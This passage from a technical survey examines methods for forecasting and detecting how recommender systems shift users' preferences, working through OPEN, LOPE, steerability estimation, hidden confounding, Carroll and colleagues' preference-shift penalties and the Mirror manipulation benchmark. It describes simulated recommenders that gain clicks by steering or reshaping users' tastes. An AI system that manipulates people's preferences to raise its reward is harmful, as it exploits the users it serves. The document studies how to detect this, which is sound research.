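In the example, both sums average 0.25 per period, so θ̂ is 1, the correct value. If the denominator is close to zero, the estimate becomes erratic. The final version of OPEN also applies the importance weights to the regression errors and divides the weights by their total, which reduces the variance.

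Chandak and colleagues ran OPEN in simulators of the toy robot, a car whose engine weakens when driven hard, a diabetes patient whose body alternates between two known states, and a fleet of air ambulances. The robot and the car change actively, the patient changes passively, and the fleet changes in both ways because demand fluctuates and heavy use slows the ambulances down. Each test used 2,000 periods of data to forecast the next 200, with 30 trials at each speed of change.

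The baselines for OPEN were weighted importance sampling on all the data, the same method on the last 400 periods, and Prognosticator. Weighted importance sampling did well when nothing changed, but its bias grew as change got faster. OPEN generally had lower bias and error under change, though its variance was sometimes high when change was fast.

OPEN also beat Prognosticator on the diabetes simulator, where change was purely passive. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to Prognosticator's sensitivity to its settings. Some of OPEN's advantage elsewhere may therefore come from better forecasting in general rather than from its handling of active change. None of the four simulators includes a user with preferences.

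### Whether OPEN could flag shaping

If the target policy is the one that collected the data, every importance weight is 1, and OPEN does not distinguish between active and passive change. Chandak and colleagues point out that the distinction is unnecessary in this case because the same policy will keep running. OPEN could therefore correctly forecast a rise in clicks without showing whether the policy caused it.

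An analyst could still adapt the method by targeting a probe policy that offers one fixed clip in one fixed position. The analyst would use the weights to estimate the probe policy's next performance after a period of mostly A, and again after a period of mostly B. Under passive change the two estimates should agree, and a gap would be a longer-run version of the probe difference Δ. Chandak and colleagues don't make this comparison. OPEN also gives no confidence intervals, so the analyst would need another way to tell a gap from noise. Its designers say it would be irresponsible to use OPEN as it stands in safety-critical settings.

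Past performance may not reveal how preferences will change, either. Chandak and colleagues give the example of an industrial motor that wears down with no effect on output until the day it breaks. Similarly, Ines might click 5 in 100 celebrity clips throughout a run of 30 and only then start clicking 30 in 100, in which case nothing in her earlier clicks would predict the jump.

### When early signals stand in for later ones

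Another way to deal with slow change is to run a new policy briefly and predict its long-term outcome from early signals. An analyst uses older data to learn how context x and early signals s, such as clicks and likes, predict a later outcome r, such as whether the user is still active in a year. Averaging those predictions over the users in the short trial gives the estimate. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, explain that this relies on surrogacy, which they write as

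r ⊥ a | x, s.

Among users with the same context and early signals, the outcome must not depend on which item a the system showed.

Preference shaping can violate this. In the two-step example, suppose the first click is the early signal and the response to A at step two is the outcome. If a user's clicks are independent given the clips, then among people who clicked the first time, the rate of clicking A at step two is 0.50 for those who first saw A and 0.20 for those who first saw B, so the early click alone can't predict both rates.

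Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation, or LOPE, allows for such differences by splitting the expected outcome into

q(x, a, s) = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s),

where g is the part that the early signals explain and h is the additional effect of the item. Surrogacy is the special case in which h is zero. The estimator averages

[π₁(s | x) / π₀(s | x)] [r − ĥ(x, a, s)] + ĥ(x, π₁)

over the older data. The ratio compares how often signals s would occur under the new policy π₁ and the old one π₀, and ĥ is a fitted model of the outcome. Many items lead to the same signals, so these weights vary no more than weights on the items themselves, and usually less. Saito and colleagues prove that LOPE is unbiased if surrogacy holds, or if ĥ correctly predicts the differences in outcome between items among users with the same early signals.

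Saito and colleagues tested LOPE on a music streaming service that had assigned about four million users at random to three policies for three weeks in May 2023. LOPE used signals from day 7 to predict streaming on day 21. Its mean squared error was 8 to 13 per cent lower than that of the doubly robust estimator, which was the next best for all three policies. The paper reports 9 to 15 per cent because it divides the difference by LOPE's own error. The test compared predictions with what real users did, so it is better evidence than a simulation, but three weeks is too short to observe the slow-forming tastes that Knight describes. LOPE also assumes that rewards follow the same distribution in the older data and the trial, though Saito and colleagues acknowledge that people may want different songs in different seasons.

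The term h captures something about the item that early signals miss, but it can mislead as a detector of preference shaping because users with the same early signals may still differ. Someone who clicks on an obscure jazz track is probably a keener listener than someone who clicks on a hit, and would stream more later in any case. The estimate of h would then differ between the tracks even if neither changed anyone's taste. An h of zero doesn't rule out shaping either, because the early clicks may already reflect the change.

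A recommender also keeps choosing items after the trial ends. Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, observe that ordinary surrogacy would then require later reward to be the same under every possible policy, given the early signals. They ask for this only of the new policy and the old one:

E_new[later reward | first h steps] = E_old[later reward | first h steps],

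where h is now the length of the trial. In simulators of HIV and sepsis treatment, the first tenth of the full period was enough for their estimators to predict whether the new policy would outperform the old one, even though the condition may not have held exactly.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender shows how the condition could fail badly. It began its run of unpopular items only after roughly a quarter of an episode, so a trial that stopped at that point would end before the tampering began. An ordinary policy might produce the same first quarter and a very different remainder.

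### A profitable shift improves the score

Suppose every assumption holds, the forecasts are perfect, and Ines will see 200 more clips. A policy that shows only football gets 40 clicks. A policy that converts her with 30 celebrity clips, then shows her 170 more that she clicks at a rate of 30 in 100, gets 1.5 + 51 = 52.5 clicks, so a perfect evaluator ranks it first. If her click rate on celebrity clips rose only to 15 in 100, that policy would get 27 clicks and rank last.

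Chandak and colleagues suggest that OPEN can identify policies that are actively causing harm, but in their experiments harm means a loss of reward. Used on a recommender with clicks as the reward, OPEN would flag a preference shift that reduces clicks and favour one that increases them. Measuring reward over a longer horizon doesn't change this. Saito and colleagues want to catch clickbait, which raises clicks this week and reduces engagement later, but their method would not flag a shift that raises engagement permanently. They and Shimizu and colleagues also extend their estimators to train policies, so a shift that raises reward could influence what a system learns to recommend as well as which system a company picks.

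The forecasting methods could still be useful if analysts used them to predict something other than reward. Analysts could forecast the response to a fixed set of clips, which the app offers in the same position to randomly chosen users, under both a candidate policy and a reference policy. For Ines, the forecast for celebrity clips would be 30 in 100 under the converting policy and 5 in 100 under the football policy. The total of 52.5 clicks does not show this 25-point difference.

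## Identifying influence from logs without randomisation

Importance weighting doesn't work when a platform always shows the item with the highest score, and an outside auditor usually can't randomise what the platform shows. The log still records how people behaved while the policy kept reacting to them, and under some conditions that is enough to work out how much the policy influenced them.

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, call this influence the steerability of consumption. Let uₜ be the platform's action in week t, such as the number of celebrity clips it recommends to a user, and xₜ the number she watches. The steerability of a change from u to u′ is

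S(u, u′) = E[xₜ | do(uₜ₋₁ = u′)] − E[xₜ | do(uₜ₋₁ = u)].

Here "do" means that someone sets the action to that value, rather than looking up weeks in which the policy happened to choose it. The 2024 version of the paper uses the term "performative effect" instead.

Ines may watch more celebrity clips only because the app shows her more of them. An analyst studying shaping could therefore let x be her response to a probe clip that the app offers every user in the same position each week. The mathematics is the same, and the app doesn't have to randomise.

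### Two explanations for the same log

Suppose next week's consumption is

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + b uₜ + noise,

where x and u are both relative to the user's usual level. The number a measures how far a habit persists on its own, and b measures the influence of recommendations.

If the platform sets its action equal to current consumption (uₜ = xₜ), the equation becomes xₜ₊₁ = (a + b) xₜ + noise. Ten extra clips this week then lead on average to nine extra next week, whether a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 or a = 0.9 and b = 0. The two cases produce identical data however long the log, although recommendations have a large effect in the first and none in the second.

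Now suppose the platform reacts a week late, so that uₜ = xₜ₋₁. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, ten extra clips in a single week lead to 5 extra the following week and 6.5 the week after, when the recommendations respond. If a = 0.9 and b = 0, they lead to 9 and then 8.1. An analyst can recover a and b by regressing each week's consumption on that of the two previous weeks, as long as outside events keep those two weeks' consumption from being perfectly correlated.

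The delay helps only if habits depend on the latest week alone. Suppose taste has a longer memory of its own:

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + c xₜ₋₁ + b uₜ + noise.

When uₜ = xₜ₋₁, we can estimate only the sum b + c from the log. A sum of 0.4 could come from the platform's influence or from people returning to a subject unprompted after two weeks.

### The platform as a controller

Cheng and colleagues treat the platform as a controller, which repeatedly observes a system and acts on it, as a thermostat does with a room. Their general model is

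xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ
uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁).

The function f describes how consumption carries over, g the effect of recommendations, h the platform's response to consumption, and r the carry-over from the platform's previous action. The noise ξ stands for outside events, such as a news story or a new trend. The policy itself can be deterministic.

They prove that an auditor can identify steerability from current consumption, the current action and the next week's consumption under two conditions:

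- Outside events shift consumption in each of the two preceding periods. These shocks must be independent of one another and able to take any value.
- The platform is responsive, which means that changes in consumption carry through to its later actions. Formally, r(h(y) + c) must be able to reach every possible action as consumption y varies, and must change smoothly without going flat.

The auditor needs shocks in two periods because a single shock would change this week's consumption and recommendations together. The earlier shock changes last week's recommendations, which carry over into this week's, so this week's consumption and recommendations can vary separately. One shock can be enough if all four functions are linear and the auditor sees at least two consecutive actions for each user.

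The example is consistent with the theorem. If the action equals current consumption, then h(x) = x and r = 0. So r(h(y) + c) is always zero, and the platform isn't responsive.

The week-late rule falls outside the model because the action depends on neither current consumption nor the previous action. Adding last week's consumption to the current state would bring the rule inside the model, but r would still be zero and the condition would still fail. It should fail, because the larger state also allows habits to depend on last week's consumption, the longer memory that made b and c inseparable.

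A policy that averages current consumption with its own previous action meets the condition. Cheng and colleagues derive a rule of this kind for a system that slightly adjusts the number of ads it serves after each observation. Suppose two users both watch 10 clips more than usual this week. Last week the app recommended 6 more than usual to one and 14 more to the other, so it now recommends 8 and 12 more. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, they will watch 8.2 and 9.8 extra clips next week. If a = 0.9 and b = 0, both will watch 9. Dividing the gap in next week's consumption by the gap in this week's recommendations gives b.

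Even here, the two users received different recommendations only because they had watched different amounts. A deterministic policy's actions depend only on the recorded history and where the policy started, so any apparent effect of the recommendations could be a direct effect of that history. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the current state contains everything in the past that still matters. Cheng and colleagues argue that long-range effects on consumption are few, and that an analyst can add lasting habits to the state. Their argument is harder to accept for tastes that take years to form, as Knight thinks tastes in music do.

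The independence of the shocks matters too. A World Cup raises interest in football for several weeks. Suppose recommendations have no effect, a is 0.5, and 40 per cent of each week's shock carries over to the next. Then

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 xₜ − 0.2 xₜ₋₁ + new noise.

An analyst who knows that the platform reacts a week late would conclude that b is −0.2, and that recommending football makes people less interested in it.

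### Estimating steerability

One of the paper's two estimators groups weeks by their previous consumption. Within each group, it calculates the average consumption that followed a given action, then averages these results across groups, weighted by group size. Every group must contain some weeks with that action, which is the support condition again.

The other estimator is a two-stage regression for the linear model, applied to users who start at their usual level. The first stage regresses u₁ on x₁ to estimate C, the platform's immediate response, and x₂ on x₁ to estimate H = a + bC, the total persistence of consumption. The second stage regresses x₃ − Hx₂ on u₂ − Cx₂, and the slope estimates b.

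With the averaging policy, C is 0.5, so if a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, H is 0.7. A user who watches 10 extra clips in each of weeks one and two gets 5 and then 7.5 extra recommendations. Apart from noise, the user then watches 8 extra clips in week three. Week two's consumption predicts 7 of those 8 clips and 5 of the 7.5 recommendations. The remainders are 1 and 2.5, and their ratio is 0.4, which equals b.

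Cheng and colleagues tested the grouping estimator on a simulated recommender with 2,000 users, 1,000 items and four topics. Users rated an item one point higher if its topic had appeared in their last three recommendations. The estimate was for one user's average rating of one topic, over 751 recommendations.

| Recommender | Approximate true rating | Estimate, adjusting for one past rating |
|---|---|---|
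| Random | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| EASE, a standard algorithm, updated as it ran | 4.76 | 4.68 |

Both estimates were slightly low, but the gap between them (0.10) was close to the true gap (0.11). The true gap arose because EASE repeated topics more often. Adjusting for three past ratings would have matched the user's memory, but 4 of the 27 combinations of past ratings never occurred together with the topic, so the estimator returned no estimate.

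The paper's real data are avocado prices and sales in two American regions from 2015 to 2018, with price as the action and sales as consumption. After adjustment for one earlier period, high prices were associated with about 15 per cent fewer sales than low prices. With adjustment for nine periods, half of the sales histories in the data had no high-price case for comparison, which shows how quickly a log can run out of comparable cases as the history lengthens. The 15 per cent estimate can't be checked because the true effect is unknown, and an event that raised both prices and sales would bias it however long the history used.

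Assuming a short memory can still be reasonable when data are limited. Cheng and colleagues simulated systems with a longer memory and gave each estimator 256 samples. When older effects were no stronger than recent ones and the system had at least 8 variables, the short-memory regression had lower error than a method that adjusted for the whole recorded history. When older effects were at least ten times as strong, the short-memory regression did better only in systems with about 77 or more variables. It did better in those cases because the full-history method had too little data for so many variables, so the short-memory regression's bias may still have been large.

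### Learning from predictions that a system has already used

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study the same problem without following people over time. A lender predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The analyst has her features X, the prediction Ŷ and the outcome Y, and wants

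M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for people with features x if the lender had given them prediction ŷ.

"Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions" proves that M can't be identified without further assumptions when the prediction rule is deterministic. Everyone with the same features gets the same prediction, so the effect of the prediction can't be separated from that of the features using the log. The paper then describes three cases in which M can be identified.

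If a system adds random noise to its predictions, people with the same features receive different predictions. Some systems already add noise for other reasons, such as protecting privacy. The log supports conclusions only about new models whose predictions fall within the range the noise covers.

An analyst can identify a prediction's influence from logs if the prediction model is known to be more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the outcome is Y = X + 0.4Ŷ and the system predicts Ŷ = X². If the analyst knows that the direct effect of X is a straight line, any curve in the data must come from the prediction. Without that knowledge, the analyst couldn't rule out an outcome of X + 0.4X² with no influence from the prediction, because the data would be the same. Identifying steerability depends in the same way on the assumption of short memory.

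When a recommender sorts predictions into categories, an analyst can estimate its influence by comparing users just above and below a cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose an app puts celebrity news at the top of the feed for users whose predicted interest is at least 0.50. Users at 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly alike but see different feeds. If their responses to the same celebrity clip differ sharply a week later, the feed is a likely cause. This method estimates the effect only for users near the cutoff. To extend the estimate to everyone, the analyst must assume that the effects of features and predictions are additive.

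Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results on census records with simulated effects of prediction. When the predictions were a deterministic linear function of the features, a regression that included the prediction estimated its effect as 1 + α instead of the true α. This regression did worse under a new prediction model than one that ignored predictions. When the researchers added noise, rounded the predictions or used a more complicated prediction model, the regression that included predictions had the same error as one trained on data from the new model.

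These results assume that predictions leave people's features unchanged. In a recommender, the features include past clicks, which earlier recommendations influenced, so the method suits a single round of prediction better than months of use. The method also requires the log to record the predictions. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) argues for setting some predictions by intervention, as in a randomised trial, because people who received different predictions in the ordinary way also have different features, which could account for differences in their outcomes.

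### Hidden confounding

All of these methods assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the recommendation and the response. Even a platform that chose the policy itself may not meet this assumption, because the team that trained the ranker may have used features that the log doesn't store. Public datasets often leave out most of the context. An analyst who lacks the propensities then has to estimate them from the features that remain. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that published work often simplifies further by assuming that propensities are the same for every user.

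They illustrate the danger with a niche item and one of general appeal. Choosing particular values for their example gives:

| Users | Share | Click rate, niche item | Click rate, popular item | Chance that the policy shows the niche item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Everyone else | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Showing everyone the niche item would get 0.40 clicks per user, and showing everyone the popular item would get 0.70. Suppose the log doesn't record who is a fan. The policy shows the niche item to 42 per cent of users, and 36 of every 42 who see it are fans, so its click rate in the log is 0.86. An analyst who estimates its propensity as 0.42 for everyone and reweights by that also gets 0.86, and wrongly chooses the niche item. In this example, the analyst ranks the items correctly only if the policy shows each group its less suitable item more than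 22 per cent of the time.

The standard checks don't catch the error. One tests whether the importance weights average 1, and here they do, since 0.42 × (1/0.42) = 1. Jeunen and London prove that this always happens when the analyst estimates propensities from overall frequencies. Another compares the propensities with how often the policy showed each item, and these match by construction.

In *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021) argue that the deployed recommender is a confounder when researchers use its log to compare new models, because it affects which feedback exists. They estimate propensities to correct for this. Jeunen and London object that the correction treats those propensities as independent of the user, and so omits the kind of factor that matters in their own example.

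Hidden confounding can also look like preference shaping. Suppose half of an app's users are celebrity fans, who click a certain celebrity clip at a rate of 0.50, and the rest click it at 0.20. What users have seen before affects neither rate. The policy shows celebrity news first to 80 per cent of fans and 20 per cent of the others, and a week later the app offers everyone the clip. Among users who saw celebrity news first, the click rate is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.44. Among those who saw something else first, it is 0.26. The difference of 0.18 looks like a shift in preferences, although no user's tastes changed.

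If each row held the true propensity, 0.80 or 0.20, reweighting would give 0.35 for both groups, even if no column recorded who is a fan. It is therefore much safer to store the probability at the moment of the choice than to reconstruct it afterwards.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

An analyst who can't rule out a hidden factor can still ask how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. This is called sensitivity analysis. In the simplest version, the factor is something a user either has or lacks, and having it raises the later click rate by γ in both groups. If it is present in a share p₁ of the users who saw celebrity news first and p₀ of the others, it produces a false difference of

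γ (p₁ − p₀).

To explain away a shift of 0.18, the factor would need one of these combinations, or others between them.

| Increase in click rate due to the factor | Required gap in its frequency between the groups |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 18 points |
| 0.60 | 30 points |
| 0.30 | 60 points |
| 0.18 | 100 points |

The fans in the example fit the 0.30 row because they make up 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. A single factor would have to raise the click rate by at least 0.18 to account for the whole result. With 5,000 users in each group, the margin of error from chance is about 0.02, so a factor that accounted for 0.16 would leave a remainder indistinguishable from zero.

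A common way to judge whether such a hidden factor is plausible is to compare it with factors that the log records. If heavy use of the app raises the click rate by 0.10 and is 20 percentage points more common in one group, leaving it out would create a false difference of only 0.02, and the hidden factor would have to create one nine times as large. This comparison can be too reassuring for a recommender, because recommenders are trained to find whatever predicts clicks. A feature that the ranker used but the log omits may well be a stronger predictor than anything recorded. Advertising researchers can judge hidden bias more reliably where they can compare observational estimates with randomised experiments.

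An analyst can treat the memory assumption in the same way. For the platform that reacts a week late, the data fix b + c at 0.4, where b is the influence of recommendations and c is the strength with which habits carry over from two weeks back. If the analyst has good reason to think that c is between 0 and 0.1, then b is between 0.3 and 0.4. If c could be as high as 0.4, the log is compatible with recommendations having no influence.

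## User models learned from logs and the preference shifts they predict

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues propose a way to predict how a new recommender would change users' tastes before anyone uses it. A platform would train a model of its users on old logs, let the new recommender serve that model, and track how the simulated tastes develop. A neural network has to learn from recorded recommendations and choices how tastes change, whereas Jiang and colleagues and Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that rule themselves for their simulations.

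### From choices to preferences

Each user has hidden preferences u, a list of numbers that gives every item x a value, written x·u. The system shows a slate s, which is a list of items, and the user picks one. An assumed choice model links the two:

P(x | s, u) ∝ P(s = x) e^(β x·u)

P(s = x) is the share of items in the slate that are of type x, and β sets how consistently the user picks what she values most. Suppose a slate is half football and half celebrity news, and Ines values football at 1 and celebrity news at 0. She picks football 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 98 per cent of the time if β is 4.

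The network reads a user's slates and choices so far and outputs a probability for each set of preferences she might now have. No log contains the true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues train the network on choices:

P(next choice | history, next slate) = Σ P(next choice | u, next slate) × P(u | history),

summed over all possible preferences u. When the network predicts the wrong choice, training adjusts its estimate of u.

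To forecast the effects of a new policy, the analyst gives the network a real user's history and lets the policy pick the next slate. The network simulates the user's choice, the analyst adds the slate and the choice to the history, and the process repeats. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences at each future step.

The users in the log have already spent time with the old policy, which may have shaped their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore train two more networks to estimate how those preferences would have developed if a different policy had been in place from the start. One infers a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and the other predicts forward from that estimate. These predictions were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts, partly because the networks recover only the initial preferences and not the rest of the user's starting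 state, such as what she expected the feed to show.

### Safe shifts

A forecast of changed preferences doesn't show whether the change is a problem. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad changes directly. They name a few "safe shifts" that they are prepared to trust, and measure how far a policy's effects depart from them:

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ], summed over the steps t.

Under the policy, the user has preferences uₜ and picks item xₜ; uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ are the preferences she would have had under a safe shift. If Ines values a celebrity clip at 0.8 under the policy but would have valued it at 0.1 under a safe shift, picking it adds 0.7 to D.

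The paper uses two baselines for safe preferences. One is the user's initial preferences, which makes every change suspect. The other is the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, which the paper calls natural preference shifts.

D covers only the items that users pick, so if Ines loses her taste for cooking and the policy never offers her cooking items, D stays the same. D can also be negative, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

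A platform can train a policy to maximise engagement minus a multiple of D for each baseline. This objective expands to a weighted sum of three values for the same chosen items, scored under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues weight the three equally, which amounts to subtracting a third of each D. Engagement that comes entirely from a shift therefore still counts for a third of what it would without the penalties, so the policy keeps some incentive to exploit shifts.

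### The test on simulated users

Nobody can check an estimate of hidden preferences against real people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and users value items that point the same way as their preferences. Users' preferences start at around 130 degrees and drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees choose more predictably, which yields more engagement, and the effect is much stronger at 270. The researchers chose this arrangement so that a long-horizon policy would gain by shifting users' preferences.

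The simulated log held 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and the rest for checking predictions. The policies were first trained and scored on the true simulated users, so that errors in the learned model would not affect the assessment of the metrics. The long-horizon policies used a discount factor of 0.99 and the myopic ones 0.

| Policy | Engagement | Same items, initial preferences | Same items, natural preferences | Combined |
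|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon policy earned the most engagement, but with items that users would have valued at about zero under their original preferences. That value is close to a direct measurement of exploitation, but it slightly overstates the harm because users whose preferences had not changed would have picked different items from the same slates and liked them better. The myopic policy shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less.

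The penalised long-horizon policy was trained to raise the combined score, so its 16.05 shows that training worked but doesn't establish that users were better off. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but 5.28 is about 30 per cent below 7.49. The chosen items also matched users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so the policy was partly serving tastes that people no longer had. Kasirzadeh and Evans's remedy has the same drawback.

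### How well the learned model did

A real platform would have to calculate these scores with the learned model. Its estimates for the two long-horizon policies in the table compare with the true values as follows.

| Measure | Unpenalised, true | Unpenalised, estimated | Penalised, true | Penalised, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
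| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Combined | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The model correctly ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised policy's D from initial preferences at 4.30, when the true value was 7.57, and its D from natural preferences at 3.53, when the true value was 8.58. An auditor using the model would have detected the problem but estimated it at about half its true size.

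Carroll and colleagues also trained policies entirely inside the learned model, as a platform might do to avoid experimenting on people. The penalised policy scored 15.52 with the true users, nearly as well as the one trained on them directly. The unpenalised policy scored 3.36, although the model had estimated 7.17. The model made both harmful policies look safer than they were. It also ranked the two penalised policies in the wrong order, though their true scores were close.

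A likely reason is that the unpenalised policies led users into histories that the log rarely contained. In half of the logged trajectories, the system showed a random slate concentrated on one kind of content at each step. In the other half, it showed an even mix of content 80 per cent of the time and a random concentrated slate otherwise. Neither method kept pushing users in one direction for ten steps.

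In other respects these logs were unusually favourable. The system chose each slate without using any information about the user, so there was no hidden confounding. The paper also reports that the model could forecast how tastes would evolve under random recommendations, a policy it had not been trained on. But that policy always shows the even mix, which made up about 40 per cent of the logged slates and would have been the only slate shown in about 5 per cent of the trajectories. Forecasting the effects of a very different policy is harder, as the errors for the unpenalised policies show.

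Carroll and colleagues expect a real platform's logs to come from many diverse policies. Platforms do run many versions of their recommenders, but if all of them were trained on clicks, they may all recommend celebrity news to celebrity fans. In that case, whether similar users received different recommendations matters more than the number of policies.

The simulation also made random recommendations look like a better stand-in for natural preference change than they are. Its catalogue was spread evenly around the circle, so random recommendations favoured no particular taste. With an uneven catalogue, they would favour the dominant content, and the metric would penalise a policy that moved users away from that content because it departed from "natural" preferences.

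### Accurate clicks, wrong preferences

A model can predict clicks perfectly and still be wrong about preferences. Ines, again with β at 1, picks celebrity news 27 per cent of the time from slates that are half football and half celebrity news. The app then moves the celebrity clips to the top, which doubles her odds of picking one over football and raises her rate to 42 per cent. A choice model that ignores position can fit the new rate exactly by reducing football's estimated lead in her preferences from 1 to 0.31. Its click forecasts would be right as long as the celebrity clips stayed at the top, even though her preferences had not changed.

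The consistency parameter β causes a similar difficulty. Someone who values football 1 point more than celebrity news, with β at 1, makes the same choices as someone who values it 0.25 points more, with β at 4. The log doesn't distinguish them, yet D would be four times as large for one as for the other. Because the simulated users must always pick something, a user who tired of everything equally would also keep making the same choices. An option to pick nothing would help, and Carroll and colleagues note that a designer could add one to every slate.

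The paper acknowledges that different beliefs about preferences can produce identical choices. In its tests, it was enough to assume that preferences formed a mixture of bell curves around the circle. When the method used a choice model in which β varied across the circle in the wrong way, its estimates remained close to the best possible ones, although a larger error made them worse. Choice models nearer the truth predicted held-out choices better, so a platform could compare several candidates and keep the best predictor. This comparison can't help when two models predict the same choices, as in the examples of position and β.

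Dropping the assumption would be even harder, because the analyst would have to learn from choices alone both how preferences change and how they lead to choices. The paper's defence is that earlier simulations assumed the whole process of preference change, so assuming only the choice model is an improvement.

Even with the right choice model, confounding can make the forecast wrong. In the earlier example of hidden celebrity fans, the policy showed celebrity news first mainly to fans, and 44 per cent of the people who saw it first clicked a celebrity clip a week later. A network trained on that log would estimate that rate correctly, but unless something else in the history revealed who the fans were, it would also forecast 44 per cent for a policy that showed everyone celebrity news first. The true rate under that policy would be 35 per cent. Testing on held-out data from the old policy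 wouldn't reveal the error, because the same association holds in that data.

### A benchmark for manipulation

In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) use simulated users to compare standard recommendation algorithms. Their benchmark, Mirror, first shows each simulated user every document on its own, so that other documents can't influence the response. The probability of a click is taken as the user's initial preference for that document. They then create training logs with policies they choose, train each algorithm on those logs, and have it recommend documents to the same users.

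Their Manipulation Score compares a ranked list with an "unbiased" ranking of the same documents, sorted by initial preference. Let C be the click rate and F the share of clicks that go to the user's initial favourites, with the subscript D for the tested list and U for the unbiased one. The score is

exp( max{(F_U − F_D)/(F_U + F_D), 0} + max{(C_D − C_U)/(C_D + C_U), 0} ),

which runs from 1 to about 7.4. If the unbiased ranking has a click rate of 0.20 with 80 per cent of clicks on favourites, and the tested list has 0.25 with 60 per cent, the score is 1.29.

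Zhu and colleagues intend the score to flag lists that gain clicks while drawing users away from their favourites, but the formula adds the two terms, so either alone can raise the score. A list that gets more clicks and sends a larger share of them to favourites also scores above 1, even though this seems like an improvement.

One of their simulations shows what the score can detect. Users choose among travel options that differ in price and time. Their favourite is fast and fairly expensive. A second option is slower and cheaper, and a third is similar to the second but slower and more expensive. Placing the second and third options at the top makes the second look good by comparison, which is known as the decoy effect. The click rate rises from 0.256 to 0.264, and the favourite's share of clicks falls from 50 to 24 per cent. Users' underlying preferences stay the same throughout, so the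 ranking steers their choices without shaping their preferences.

A more realistic test used a click model trained on web search records, with 35,000 queries. DeepFM and LambdaFM score each document separately, while SetRank uses the whole list. Half the training data came from the unbiased ranking and half from a greedy policy that tried every order and used the one with the most expected clicks.

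| Ranking method | Click rate | Share of clicks on favourites | Manipulation Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased ranking | 0.1961 | 0.8383 | 1 |
| DeepFM | 0.2010 | 0.7467 | 1.1217 |
| LambdaFM | 0.2012 | 0.7188 | 1.1537 |
| SetRank | 0.2031 | 0.7293 | 1.1382 |
| Greedy policy | 0.2323 | 0.5500 | 1.3838 |

Of the three algorithms, SetRank predicted held-out clicks best and got the most clicks from users, but fewer of those clicks went to favourites than with DeepFM. These differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. LambdaFM got fewer clicks than SetRank but had the highest score of the three, because the score also rises when a list merely ranks favourites badly.

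The training data had a clearer effect. As the greedy policy's share of the log grew, all three algorithms generally got more clicks, and a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites. The algorithms were trained only to rank documents from recorded clicks, so a platform that replaces a manipulative policy with a simpler one trained on the old policy's logs may reproduce much of the same behaviour.

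### Measuring shifts over several rounds

For repeated recommendations, Zhu and colleagues use a metric called Preference Shift. They rank each user's favourite documents at the start and again at round r, showing each document on its own both times, and calculate

PS = 1 − (1 − p) Σ pᵏ⁻¹ Aₖ, summed over depths k = 1, 2, 3, …

Aₖ is the fraction of the top k documents that the two lists share, and p, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the lower ranks get. A PS of 0 means identical rankings and 1 means no overlap. If a user's top two documents swap places and the rest stay the same, PS equals 1 − p, so the same small change scores 0.5 when p is 0.5 but 0.1 when p is 0.9. PS also does not detect when a user's favourite topic stays the same but their interest in it becomes much more intense, the kind of narrowing that Jiang and colleagues simulated.

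In a simulation with ten topics and up to 20 rounds, a planning policy that chose topics for their long-run clicks got fewer clicks than the unbiased policy for nine rounds and more from the tenth onwards. Its Preference Shift was 0.0203, compared with 0.0024 for the unbiased policy. The planner gained by moving users to topics with better documents, which used up less of their limited time, although its early losses and later gains resemble those of a policy that gives up clicks at first to change users' tastes. Preference Shift treats moves towards better and worse material alike.

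A similar test used a model of players trained on logs from NetEase Games. It compared dynamic algorithms, which update on a user's latest clicks, with static versions, which see only the user's initial history. All of the training data came from a policy trained with reinforcement learning to maximise clicks.

| Policy | Click rate | Share of clicks on favourites | Preference Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
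| Ranking by initial preference | 0.4375 | 0.9998 | 0.6495 |
| GRU, static | 0.4643 | 0.6967 | 0.7575 |
| GRU, dynamic | 0.4855 | 0.6373 | 0.7655 |
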